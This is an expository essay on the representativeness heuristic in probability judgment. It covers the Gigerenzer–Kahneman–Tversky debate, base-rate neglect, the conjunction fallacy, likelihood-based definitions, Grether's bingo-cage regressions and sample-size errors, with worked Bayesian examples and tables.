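Gigerenzer wrote in 1991 that base-rate neglect "disappears" when people draw the samples themselves. Kahneman and Tversky objected that the average answers still departed from Bayes' rule for every description, always in the direction that representativeness predicts. They reported deviations of 6.6 to 15.5 points for six informative descriptions. The original table has five informative descriptions and one uninformative one (Dick), and its smallest deviation is 6.5, but this does not affect their point. Only one of the six deviations was statistically significant, though six deviations in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Kahneman and Tversky also cited other experiments in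 which participants underweighted base rates after drawing random samples, such as numbered balls from a bingo cage.

So "disappears" was too strong. But the objection about when people use the heuristic still holds, because drawing a sheet from an urn nearly doubled the effect of the base rate without changing how much Jack resembles an engineer.

In their second experiment, Gigerenzer and colleagues used a problem familiar to German students from everyday life. The students read how many of 34 games a football team had won in a season and the half-time score of one of those games, picked at random. They then estimated the probability that the team had won that game. The median answers of 48 students were close to what Bayes' rule gives, assuming they treated a one-goal lead as twice as common in games the team won as in the others. For a team with 10 wins, a one-goal lead changes the odds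 from 10 to 24 to 20 to 24, a probability of 45%. For a team with 19 wins, the same lead gives 72%.

The experimenters chose the likelihood ratio of 2 to fit the answers, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The large effect of the base rate does not depend on that choice. In a real season of 306 games, one-goal leads were about three times as common in wins, so the students underestimated the evidence, though they combined it with the base rate correctly. None of them reported judging by resemblance alone.

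Even Tversky and Kahneman's moderate hypothesis of 1981 implies that base rates should have had too little effect. The result conflicts with that hypothesis if half-time scores prompt people to use the heuristic, but the definition does not settle whether they should prompt it. A half-time lead is typical of a won game, much as an interest in mathematical puzzles is typical of an engineer.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed that people's answers depend on how they mentally represent a problem, which in turn depends on its presentation and their experience with its content. They predicted in advance that drawing and football would increase the use of base rates. But "problem representation" is also a flexible term, and the same objection applies until someone specifies how people will represent a given problem.

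### Base-rate neglect without resemblance

In *Representativeness Reconsidered*, Bar-Hillel (1982) gave three reasons to doubt that base-rate neglect is a test of the heuristic, although both sides treated it as one.

People sometimes neglect base rates even when they have no description to compare with a stereotype. In one problem, the suicide rate among young adults is three times as high for single people as for married people, and people are asked what proportion of the young adults who died by suicide were single. The common answer is 75%, which is right only if the age group has as many single people as married people. If one in five were single, the proportion would be (3 × 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 43%. Similarity to a stereotype cannot explain the mistake, because the problem does not describe anyone.

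Her second reason was that people sometimes consider the supposedly neglected factors when a task gives them no resemblance to judge by. They know, for instance, that a large sample is more likely than a small one to give an accurate estimate of an average. Her third reason was that these factors can affect people's confidence even when they can judge by resemblance. Learning that personality sketches were poor guides, for example, affected people's confidence.

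Bar-Hillel therefore separated two kinds of error. Some, such as the conjunction fallacy, follow directly from substituting similarity for probability, because similarity has a different logic. Others, such as base-rate neglect, arise because people fail to combine their impression of similarity with other information. Her later review, *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, treats neglect of sample size and of predictability in the same way as base-rate neglect.

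If she is right, base-rate neglect is weak evidence for the heuristic, and experiments that reduce the neglect are weak evidence against the heuristic. A person who draws Jack's description from an urn may still begin by comparing him with an engineer, and then make better use of the base rate. In the 1988 experiment, about 41% of participants in each group described something similar. They reported that they judged resemblance first and considered the base rate only if resemblance did not decide the matter.

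Researchers have sometimes grouped the errors together. A web page titled *representativeness heuristic* describes a scale by Yoon and colleagues (2021) that combines base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, insensitivity to sample size and two errors about random sequences. Correct answers score 1 and biased answers score 0. A low score on such a scale shows that a person makes these errors, but not that similarity caused them.

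### Frequency wording

In the Linda problem, the argument was about the wording of the question. Gigerenzer noted that frequentism, the most common school of statistics, applies probability only to repeated events, not to single ones such as whether Linda is a bank teller. He suggested that ordinary people make a similar distinction. In two experiments by Klaus Fiedler, 91% and 83% of people ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller when they judged probability. When Fiedler asked how many women out of 100, or some other number, fitted each description, the figures fell to 22% and 17%. Gigerenzer thought the representativeness heuristic could not account for such a large change, because the new question doesn't change how much Linda resembles a feminist.

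Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that they had discovered this effect themselves. In 1983 they had asked people about a survey of 100 men. When people estimated percentages, 65% of them gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they estimated numbers of men, only 25% did. Kahneman and Tversky argued that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. This works only if the same person judges both groups, so they predicted that the error would return when different people judged each group.

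They tested the prediction by asking Stanford students to estimate, among 1,000 women who fit Linda's description, the number of bank tellers, the number of feminist bank tellers, or both. Of the 36 students who estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. Among those who estimated only one, the median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. The difference was statistically significant, although each of these groups had only about 30 students.

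Gigerenzer answered that nobody had contradicted themselves, because no student in the separate groups had given both numbers. He also denied claiming that all judgments of frequency are sound, and said he had specified in his own models when they are not. He compared the idea that counting provides a cue which makes the right answer obvious to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties".

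Kahneman and Tversky had the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Whether or not the students made an error, it needs explaining why one group's estimate for a smaller class was higher than the other group's estimate for the class that contains it. The heuristic predicted this result, and the prediction could have failed. The prediction needed no formula, because it required only that Linda resemble a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Gigerenzer's complaint is stronger when the same people judge both classes, because the verbal account can then attribute an error to resemblance and a correct answer to the cue. It does not predict that 64% will answer correctly, or even that most will.

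### What counts as similar

How similar two things are depends on which features one counts and how one weights them. Psychologists have proposed exact models of similarity, including one by Tversky himself in 1977, but Gigerenzer complained that nobody had worked out how the heuristic related to any of them. If researchers choose the features after seeing people's answers, the explanation becomes circular, because they use representativeness to explain people's probability judgments and then use the same judgments as evidence of representativeness.

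Whether people prefer the sample with 50 men out of 100 or the one with 53, a researcher can call their choice representative, since the first matches the population's proportions and the second reflects the irregularity of chance. The 1972 definition includes both features but no rule for weighing them.

Bar-Hillel discussed a similar case. In one school programme 65% of the pupils are boys, and in another 45% are. People expect a class with a small majority of boys to belong to the first programme, apparently because boys are the majority in both the class and that programme. Bar-Hillel thought the distance between the class and each programme should instead be measured in standard deviations, which puts a class with 52% boys closer to the second programme. Both approaches compare the class with the programmes, as the heuristic requires, but they give opposite answers.

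The word "representativeness" can be interpreted in more ways because it covers four different relations, which involve values, instances, samples, and causes and effects. Kahneman and Tversky's general definition allows the thing compared to be a coin, a person or the world economy, and Gigerenzer quoted it as an example of how little they had specified. Tversky and Kahneman had given a partial answer in 1981, when they suggested that an instance is a sample with one member and a value is an instance with one attribute. This would mean that the first three relations differ mainly in complexity, but it does not cover causes and effects.

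Even the causal relation includes more than one kind of judgment. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that an effect may be representative because people think the cause produces it, or because the two frequently occur together, as high fever and pneumonia do. In their study of internists, rankings of symptoms by representativeness and by probability were almost the same. But if doctors consider a symptom representative when it often accompanies the disease, their rankings of representativeness are already judgments of frequency, and we would expect the two rankings to agree.

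### Measuring representativeness instead of defining it

Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters can measure representativeness by asking people, in which case nobody has to choose the features in advance. They added that studies of loudness or fairness also depend on what participants understand by the word, not on the experimenter's theory. In the outcome-ranking design, one group's ranking defines representativeness, and a different group judges probability. This breaks the circle described above, since the evidence about similarity no longer comes from the judgments it is meant to explain.

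Measurement is not enough by itself, however. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman had set three conditions for using representativeness to explain judgments of probability:

- People can make meaningful judgments of how representative something is.
- They do not base these judgments on impressions of probability or frequency.
- Representativeness follows a logic of its own, which differs systematically from that of probability.

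The rankings of Tom W. and Linda support the first condition, since people gave them readily and largely agreed. The conjunction experiments support the last, because adding a detail can make a description more representative but never more probable. The condition about frequency is harder to check. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned that people consider a robin a more typical bird than a chicken, although robins are less frequent, so typicality does not simply follow how common a kind of bird is. But people might still rely on an impression of frequency if they judge typicality by how common a robin's *features* are among birds.

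The outcome-ranking design can refute the claim that people judge probability by similarity alone. The claim would have been false if the probability ranking had moved from the similarity ranking towards the base rates. Whether a Bayesian's ranking would move depends on the strength of the evidence. The table takes three base rates from the Tom W. study and adds invented figures for how many students in each field fit a sketch.

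| Field | Base rate | Fit a revealing sketch | Base rate × fit | Fit a vague sketch | Base rate × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 40% | 2.8% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Library science | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

With the revealing sketch, someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly ranks the fields in the same order as someone who considers only the fit. With the vague sketch, the person following Bayes' rule moves humanities ahead of library science. A high correlation between judgments of similarity and probability is therefore evidence of base-rate neglect only if the sketch is a weak guide, so the study that varied the stated accuracy of the sketches matters more than the correlation for Tom W. Gigerenzer dismissed the Tom W. result because nobody told participants that Tom had been chosen at random. Kahneman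 and Tversky replied that the larger study in the same article did mention random sampling and gave the same result.

The correlations also compare average ranks, which can hide differences between people. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' experiment with engineers and lawyers, students reported strategies ranging from using only the base rate to using only resemblance, and their answers differed accordingly.

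More basically, a correlation does not show which judgment produces the other. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that their analysis "only assumes" that people use representativeness to assess probability and not the reverse. Using separate groups prevents anyone from copying an answer from one question to the other, but both groups could still think in the same way. The conjunction experiments are stronger evidence here because adding the word "feminist" makes the target match Linda better, and the target's judged probability rises with the match.

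The Tom W. and Linda results leave open whether people judge similarity itself or likelihood. People asked how similar Tom W. is to a typical computer science student might consider how common people like him are among computer science students, and people asked how probable it is that he studies computer science might consider the same thing. The two rankings would then agree almost perfectly because both groups had estimated a likelihood. The Linda results don't rule this out, since women like her may well be more common among feminist bank tellers than among bank tellers in general. Similarity ratings can't distinguish the two accounts, because the ratings would be the same under either. An experimenter would need cases in which similarity and likelihood lead to different answers.

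## Representativeness defined as likelihood

The simplest specification equates representativeness with a likelihood. If R(d,h) is how representative some data *d* are of a hypothesis *h*, then

R(d,h) = P(d|h)

On this definition, Steve's description is representative of librarians to the extent that librarians tend to fit it. Tenenbaum and Griffiths wrote the formula in this form and saw its appeal because, other things being equal, the more often *h* produces an outcome, the better an example of *h* that outcome should be. They attributed the proposal to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*.

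Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed a narrower definition, in a short passage near the end of a paper about how people solve numerical problems. They complained that nobody had explained how people compute the similarity between *d* and *h*, or how they turn it into a probability. They then suggested defining representativeness as the likelihood and treating the heuristic as a "special case of the Fisherian algorithm". Someone who follows this algorithm reports P(d|h) when asked for P(h|d). This counts as the representativeness heuristic only when the likelihood can be interpreted as a degree of similarity. They thought this condition failed for most of the problems they studied. For example, they wrote that it makes little sense to ask how representative a mother's German measles are of her child's illness.

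Tenenbaum and Griffiths state the formula without this condition, and they tested it on a different kind of judgment. They asked people to judge how representative something was, whereas Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wanted to explain how people use representativeness to judge probability. The formula could therefore fail to explain the representativeness ratings even if people do answer questions about probability with a likelihood.

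Gigerenzer and Hoffrage credited the idea to Gigerenzer and Murray's 1987 book *Cognition as Intuitive Statistics*. According to Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011), in *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats*, the book also contains an objection based on the same idea. If representativeness is the hit rate, the proportion of ill people who test positive, then it is circular to say that people's answers follow the hit rate because a positive result is more representative of ill people than of healthy ones. Gigerenzer made the same objection about Jack and the engineers in 1991. Equating representativeness with likelihood has thus served both as a criticism of the heuristic and as a proposed repair.

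Defining representativeness as likelihood only partly repairs the original account. The definition identifies the number people use but doesn't explain how they obtain it from a personality sketch, and Kahneman and Tversky had ruled out impressions of frequency as a basis for judging representativeness.

### From a likelihood to an answer

A person who has a likelihood in mind can still answer a question about probability in several ways. One is to report P(d|h) itself. Another is to compare it with the likelihood under the alternative and report the normalised likelihood, P(d|h) / (P(d|h) + P(d|not h)). A person might also use the base rate but give it too little weight:

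judged odds = (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b, with b smaller than a

Bayes' rule is the case in which both exponents, a and b, equal 1. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives the normalised likelihood, so using the normalised likelihood is an extreme form of underweighting the base rate. Reporting P(d|h) does not fit into this family, because it ignores P(d|not h) as well as the base rate.

These possibilities are easy to confuse because they can all look like base-rate neglect, but they can give very different answers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used a mammogram problem in which 1% of women have breast cancer, and 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it test positive. In their German measles problem, 0.5% of children have severe prenatal damage. The mother had German measles in early pregnancy in 40% of those cases and 0.01% of the others.

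| Problem | Bayes' rule | Reported likelihood | Normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, given a positive mammogram | 7.8% | 80% | 89% |
| Prenatal damage, given German measles | 95% | 40% | 99.98% |

In the German measles problem, reporting the likelihood gives an answer that is far too low. Normalising gives one that is slightly too high, because the evidence is so strong that the base rate hardly matters.

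### Engineers and lawyers

The engineer and lawyer problem helps distinguish these versions. Suppose that 2% of engineers and 0.5% of lawyers fit Jack's description. The normalised likelihood that he is an engineer is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. This calculation does not use the number of engineers in the group, so people told there are 30 engineers should give the same answer as people told there are 70. Dick's description is equally common in both professions, so his normalised likelihood is 50% however common it is. The median answer from both groups of participants in 1973 was also 50%.

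If people simply reported the likelihood, they would give answers such as a 2% probability that Jack is an engineer and a 0.5% probability that he is a lawyer, because few members of any profession fit a detailed description. But half of Kahneman and Tversky's participants judged the probability that Jack was an engineer and half the probability that he was a lawyer, and the two groups' answers added up to about 100%. One would expect this if people compare the two professions, and it is good evidence that they don't simply report the likelihood in this task.

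The normalised likelihood does not quite fit the answers either, since the average answer rose from 50% to 55% when the group had more engineers. The exponent b can measure this effect. Moving from 30 engineers to 70 multiplies the prior odds by 5.44, while the average answers imply that people multiplied their odds by 55/45, or 1.22. If one treats these averages as a single person's answers, b is log 1.22 / log 5.44, or about 0.12. This is close to the "little or no regard" for prior probability that Kahneman and Tversky described in 1972.

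The likelihood definition has trouble explaining how participants judged a man about whom they were told nothing. The probability of getting no description is 1 whether the man is an engineer or a lawyer, so both likelihoods are 1. Someone who reported the likelihood would be sure that he was an engineer and also sure that he was a lawyer, while someone who normalised it would answer 50%. Participants answered 30% or 70%, in line with the base rate.

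A small positive value of b cannot fix this. The likelihood ratio is 1 both for Dick and for the man without a description, so the judged odds are (prior odds)^b in both cases. But b has to be 0 to match the answers for Dick and 1 to match those for the other man. The formula needs an added rule that distinguishes an uninformative description from no description, such as "use the base rate if there is nothing to compare". The mathematics of likelihood does not supply such a rule, but Kahneman and Tversky's verbal account does so fairly naturally, because people cannot judge resemblance without something to judge.

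For Dick, b also rises above 0 when the procedure changes. In the experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students drew his description from an urn, and the two groups' answers differed by 17.8 percentage points. This difference corresponds to a b of about 0.4 if the answers were centred on 50%.

### Linda

The likelihood definition does better with the conjunction fallacy. Let T stand for "Linda is a bank teller", F for "Linda is active in the feminist movement" and *d* for her description. Every bank teller either is or is not an active feminist, so the likelihood for bank tellers in general is a weighted average of the likelihoods for these two groups:

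P(d|T) = P(F|T) × P(d|T and F) + P(not F|T) × P(d|T and not F)

Subtracting both sides from P(d|T and F) and collecting terms gives

P(d|T and F) − P(d|T) = P(not F|T) × [P(d|T and F) − P(d|T and not F)]

As long as some bank tellers are feminists and some are not, P(not F|T) is positive, so the left side has the same sign as the bracket. Linda's description therefore has a higher likelihood for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers in general exactly when it is more probable for feminist bank tellers than for non-feminist ones. Her concern with discrimination and social justice makes this almost certain.

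Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bank tellers are active feminists, and that 20 of the feminists and 18 of the other tellers fit the description.

| | Feminist bank tellers | All bank tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 1,000 |
| Number who fit the description | 20 | 38 |
| Likelihood of the description | 20% | 3.8% |

The second row satisfies the conjunction rule, as any count of people must. The likelihoods need not, because they are shares of different groups. Someone who ranks the statements by likelihood will put the feminist bank teller well ahead of the bank teller without misjudging how many women fit each description.

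The same algebra applies to the rest of the ranking, in which participants put "active feminist" above "feminist bank teller". Likelihood gives that order if Linda's description is more probable for feminists in other occupations than for feminists who work as bank tellers, which is also plausible. Normalising over a common list would not change the ranking, because it divides every likelihood by the same sum.

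A person who gives some weight to the base rate can also commit the fallacy. Suppose the person scores each statement as P(d|h)^a × P(h)^b, where a is the weight on the evidence and b is the weight on the base rate. With the figures above and a equal to 1, the feminist bank teller scores (0.2/0.038) × 0.1^b times as much as the bank teller. This is greater than 1 whenever b is below about 0.72, so fairly mild underweighting of the base rate is enough to produce the fallacy. The fallacy comes from giving the evidence more weight than the base rate. If a and b are equal, the ratio is (20/38)^a, which is always less than 1, so someone who underweights both equally will not commit it.

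These derivations show that likelihood can reproduce the conjunction fallacy, given reasonable assumptions about feminists and bank tellers, but not that people compute likelihoods.

### How often people report the likelihood

More direct evidence comes from recording how people work out their answers. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's main experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, each worked on two versions of 15 problems, a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning as they went. The problems included the mammogram problem and Linda's bank-teller question with the numbers supplied. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage credited a student with a strategy only if the notes described it and the answer matched the strategy's result, allowing for rounding.

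In one version, students read the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate as probabilities. In another, they read the same information as frequencies: 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of these 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer.

| Strategy | Probabilities (433 answers) | Frequencies (445 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 69 (16%) | 204 (46%) |
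| Reported P(d\|h) | 67 (15%) | 36 (8%) |
| Reported P(d\|h) after a small adjustment | 32 (7%) | 19 (4%) |
| P(h) × P(d\|h) | 39 (9%) | 20 (4%) |
| P(d\|h) − P(d\|not h) | 30 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
| Base rate only | 6 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Rarer strategies | 71 (16%) | 60 (13%) |
| Not identified | 119 (27%) | 89 (20%) |

When problems used probabilities, students reported the likelihood, exactly or nearly, in 23% of their answers, more often than they used Bayes' rule. In a second experiment, 15 students at the University of Constance solved 24 problems in three versions each. When the problems gave the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate as percentages, the students reported the likelihood or something close to it in 17% of answers and used Bayes' rule in 6%.

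The normalised likelihood is not on either list. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage grouped strategies that accounted for less than 1% of answers, so a few students may have used it, and others may have used it without leaving clear notes. But students who ignored the base rate and used both of the other numbers usually subtracted one from the other. The reverse is true of the engineer and lawyer problem, where normalising fits the answers and simple reporting does not. This is probably because the numerical problems stated P(d|h), so students could copy it, whereas Kahneman and Tversky did not tell their participants how many engineers are like Jack.

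Defining representativeness as the likelihood led Gigerenzer and Hoffrage to two conclusions. One was that frequencies suppress the heuristic, because reports of the likelihood fell from 99 to 55. The other was that the heuristic cannot operate when people read only how many women test positive and how many both test positive and have cancer, because the likelihood is not one of these numbers. Both conclusions are sound if using the heuristic means copying a number. It is less clear that they apply to someone who reads a personality sketch and notices a resemblance. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also said that the heuristic did not apply to most of their problems.

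Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the improvement with frequencies to a simpler calculation, not to resemblance. To solve the mammogram problem from frequencies, one divides the 8 women who have cancer and test positive by all 103 who test positive. These numbers already reflect the base rate, so a person can ignore it and still be right. With probabilities, one must multiply each likelihood by its base rate and add the products before dividing.

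Students also reported the likelihood more often when it was closer to the correct answer. Bayes' rule is P(h|d) = P(d|h) × P(h)/P(d), so the likelihood equals the posterior when the hypothesis and the data are equally probable. The further P(h)/P(d) was from 1, the less often students reported the likelihood, with correlations of −0.49 across the 15 problems and −0.59 across the 24. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage took this as a sign of a rough Bayesian intuition. If so, the students were not simply confusing the two conditional probabilities, because that confusion would be just as common when the likelihood was far from the correct answer.

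The strategies were not stable either. In the second experiment, each student answered three mathematically equivalent versions of each problem, giving 360 sets of three answers. Students used the same identifiable strategy throughout in only 16 of these sets. (One version did not state the likelihood, so nobody could have reported it all three times.) On average, a student's highest and lowest answers to the same problem were 40.5 percentage points apart.

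Earlier studies had mostly looked only at people's answers, which can be ambiguous. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a study by David Eddy in which 95 of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive mammogram between 70% and 80%. With the figures above, two methods give answers in that range: reporting the likelihood gives 80%, and subtracting the false-alarm rate from it gives 70.4%. Normalising gives 89%, which is above the range.

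### The inverse fallacy

Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) tested simple reporting in another way, by asking 45 people to judge both P(h|d) and P(not h|d). The total of the two judgements rose above or fell below 1 with the sum of the likelihoods. This also counts against normalising, because normalised likelihoods always add up to 1. For example, if the data have a probability of 0.8 under *h* and 0.6 under its alternative, someone who reports likelihoods will give answers that add up to 1.4, while someone who normalises them will give 0.57 and 0.43.

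The likelihoods also predicted how individual answers departed from Bayes' rule. Villejoubert and Mandel distinguished base-rate neglect from the inverse fallacy, which is reporting P(d|h) in place of P(h|d). When two hypotheses have equal base rates, ignoring the base rates does not cause an error, because the normalised likelihood equals the posterior. The inverse fallacy can still give the wrong answer in that case.

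This supports the Fisherian algorithm more than it supports a theory of resemblance. Juslin and colleagues make a point similar to Bar-Hillel's about base-rate neglect, but also apply it to the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people commit both errors at least as often when there is no stereotype to match. They do not deny that people respond to similarity when it is available.

### Grether's regression

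Most of these studies treat use of the base rate as something people either do or fail to do. The economist David Grether treated it as a matter of degree. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, expressed the psychologists' prediction as a special case of a more general model, which one can estimate from people's choices. Taking logarithms of the formula with exponents turns it into a sum, and adding a constant c allows for a general preference for one option:

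log judged odds = c + a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

A person who follows Bayes' rule gives both terms the same weight and has no such preference, so a = b and c = 0. Someone who relies on representativeness gives the evidence more weight than the base rate, so a is larger than b, and b is 0 if they ignore the base rate completely.

Grether's experiment replaced personality sketches with bingo cages, so that participants could see where the probabilities came from. Dickinson and Drummond describe and repeat the design in *The Effects of Total Sleep Deprivation on Bayesian Updating*. Cage A holds four green and two red balls, and Cage B holds three of each. Participants know the chance that the experimenter will use Cage A, which is one third, one half or two thirds, but they do not see which cage the experimenter uses. They watch six draws from it, with each ball put back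 before the next draw, and then say which cage it was.

A sample with four green balls has the same proportions as Cage A, and one with three has the same proportions as Cage B. The cage that matches the sample can therefore be either the more or the less probable one under Bayes' rule, while the difficulty of the choice stays the same.

| Initial chance of Cage A | Green balls drawn | Cage with the same proportions | Chance of Cage A by Bayes' rule |
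|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | B | 41% |
| 1/2 | 4 | A | 58% |
| 2/3 | 3 | B | 58% |
| 1/3 | 4 | A | 41% |
| 2/3 | 2 | Neither | 41% |

When the initial chance of Cage A is two thirds and three green balls come up, the sample looks like Cage B, but Cage A is more probable. If the initial chance of Cage A is instead one third and four green balls come up, the sample looks like Cage A, but Cage B is more probable.

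Grether found that participants who were inexperienced or had no financial reason to be accurate behaved as the psychologists predicted, but the evidence was less clear for the others. According to Dickinson and Drummond, a was larger than b in most of Grether's groups. This is better evidence for overweighting than the engineer and lawyer problem, because participants knew both the likelihoods and the base rates exactly and didn't have to trust an experimenter's claim that the sampling was random.

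It is weaker evidence about resemblance, because the design involves two different ideas of a representative sample. Four green balls match Cage A's proportions exactly and are also the most probable result from that cage, with a likelihood of 0.33, so they are its most representative sample by the likelihood definition. But the regression uses the likelihood *ratio*, which rises with each green ball and is highest for six. A high value of a means that people respond strongly to the balance of evidence between the cages, but it does not by itself show that they look for a matching sample.

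### How large the difference is

Dickinson and Drummond ran the task with 24 people, who made six choices when well rested and six more after 22 to 24 hours without sleep. They offered $12 for a correct answer on a randomly selected trial and $2 for a wrong one. When participants were rested, the estimated weights were 2.20 for the evidence and 1.46 for the base rate. The difference was in the direction Grether had found but was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

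In these estimates, the evidence counted about 1.5 times as much as the base rate. Only this relative size can be interpreted, because participants chose a cage instead of stating a probability, and estimates from a model of choices also depend on how consistent people are. The figures therefore do not mean that people gave the evidence more than twice the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

The weights that Dickinson and Drummond estimated are far from neglect of the base rate. When Cage A starts with a two-thirds chance and the sample has three green balls, the log prior odds are 0.69 in favour of Cage A and the log likelihood ratio is 0.35 in favour of Cage B. The evidence would need nearly twice the weight of the base rate for the model to favour Cage B. With the estimated weights, the model still favours Cage A.

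A direct comparison of the hard choices shows even less of an effect. Rested participants were right in 52% of the 27 cases in which the matching cage was more probable, and in 58% of the 31 cases in which it was not and the heuristic should have misled them. The numbers of cases are small and the difference is not significant, but it is the opposite of what the heuristic would produce.

After a night without sleep, the weights were 1.01 for the evidence and 0.97 for the base rate. Their relative size was closer to Bayes' rule than when people were rested, but accuracy was no higher, with 67–68% of choices correct in both conditions. Lower values for both weights may also mean less consistent choices. Eight other people did the task twice while rested, and the weight they gave the evidence did not change significantly, so practice probably does not explain the difference. The ratio of the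 weights evidently depends on people's state as well as on the problem.

In *Testing Bayes Rule and the Representativeness Heuristic* (1992), Grether reported further experiments with bingo cages in which people seemed to change strategy depending on which sample they saw, even when the problems were equivalent. He called the results "unsettling". If people do this, a single pair of weights averages over several strategies and may describe none of them. He also found three times as many nonsensical or incoherent answers when he did not pay for accuracy, and concluded that data from unpaid experiments might be contaminated. Most people in both conditions still answered reasonably.

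### When people underweight the evidence too

If people state a probability instead of choosing a cage, researchers can compare the weights people give the evidence and the base rate with 1, the weight each has under Bayes' rule, and not only with each other. This comparison can show that people underweight both. Steve's case, with 20 farmers to each librarian and a likelihood ratio of 5, shows how much the combination matters.

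| Weight on evidence (a) | Weight on base rate (b) | Judged probability that Steve is a librarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10% |

A person who gives half weight to both quantities puts the probability at 33%, which is too high even though they underweighted the evidence that favours librarian. An answer that is too high therefore does not show that someone overweighted the description. To measure a by itself, an experimenter can make the base rates equal, so that the logarithm of the prior odds is zero and b has no effect. To measure b, the experimenter can use evidence equally probable under both hypotheses, as Dick's description was meant to be.

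*The Bayesian brain*, a lecture by the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, presents estimates from a 2023 study by Zhu and Griffiths of how much weight people give to the base rate and the likelihood. Participants judged which of two urns a ball had come from, given each urn's contents and base rate. Both weights were below 1, but the weight on the base rate was close to 1, so people mainly underweighted the likelihood. Ward Edwards and others had called this pattern conservatism, and it is the opposite of what the representativeness heuristic predicts.

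Gershman explains the pattern by supposing that changing one's mind is costly. Suppose that a person wants beliefs close to the correct posterior but pays a cost, λ, for moving away from the prior. If the distances are measured with a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best compromise is

judged probability ∝ P(d|h)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The base rate keeps its full weight, and the weight on the likelihood falls as the cost λ rises. When λ is 0, the formula becomes Bayes' rule. When λ is 1, the person uses the square root of the likelihood. No value of λ makes the person give the evidence more weight than the base rate, so this model cannot produce the answers about engineers and lawyers or the conjunction fallacy with Linda.

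The distinction between relative and absolute weights does not easily reconcile the two sets of results. People could underweight both quantities and still give less weight to the base rate, but in the urn task they gave the base rate more weight. A specification with fixed values of a and b can fit the results for Jack or for the urns, but not both. Fitting both requires an explanation of what changes the weights, which critics had found missing from the verbal account.

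Juslin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in how people combine numbers. Bayes' rule requires multiplication, but people judging intuitively tend to consider one piece of information at a time and adjust their estimate up or down after each. In one of their examples, 2% of people have a disease, and 96% of people with the disease and 8% of people without it test positive. A person estimating the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease might start at 96%, lower the estimate somewhat because the disease is rare, and lower it again because of the false positives. The result depends on how important each number seems to that person, and it will usually be well above the correct answer of 20%.

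Adjustments of this kind cannot reproduce multiplication, because the right adjustment depends on the starting point. Multiplying by 0.1 means subtracting 0.81 from 0.9 but only 0.45 from 0.5. On this view, a and b vary between problems because the regression describes people's answers as if they weighted log odds, which they do not do.

Multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which makes the theory testable. In three experiments, Juslin and colleagues recast probability problems so that people could reach the correct answers by adding, and the errors became less common. People also quickly learned to answer correctly in this format, but had great difficulty learning to when they had to multiply.

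## Judgments that a likelihood does not reproduce

In the problems about Steve, Jack and the bingo cages, people judge a hypothesis from evidence, so answering with P(d|h) is a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky also gave people a hypothesis and asked them to judge the probability of an outcome. For example, they might state that half of all babies are boys and ask how probable a certain number of boys is. The correct answer is P(d|h), so a person who judged probability by likelihood would get it right. Systematic errors on such questions are therefore evidence that people use something else.

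Other evidence comes from asking people how representative something is, without mentioning probability. They often rate a less probable item as more representative than a more probable one.

### Sample size

The best-known example is the hospital problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, though the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its babies are boys, and people judge which hospital records more such days.

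In the smaller hospital, "more than 60%" means at least 10 boys out of 15. If every birth has an even chance of being a boy, the probability of exactly k boys in n births is C(n,k)/2ⁿ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k births out of n. Adding this up for 10 to 15 boys gives 4,944/32,768, or 0.151. In the larger hospital, "more than 60%" means at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of 0.068. Over a year, that comes to about 55 days in the smaller hospital and 25 in the larger one.

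Most people do not choose the smaller hospital. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* reports that, of the 50 people originally asked, 28 thought the two hospitals would count about the same number of days, 12 chose the larger hospital, and 10 chose the smaller one. People who compared the two likelihoods would have chosen the smaller hospital. If they instead compared the samples with the population, they would notice that 60% is equally far from 50% in both hospitals.

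Kahneman and Tversky had predicted this kind of error. They reasoned that sample size is not a property of the population, so it should have little or no effect on how representative a sample seems or on its judged probability. They also asked people how often various shares of boys would occur among 10, 100 or 1,000 births, and the estimates hardly changed with the number of births. For example, people put the chance of roughly 60% boys at about 15% for both 10 births and 1,000, although the true probabilities are very different.

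| Share of boys | 10 births | 100 births | 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 24.6% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
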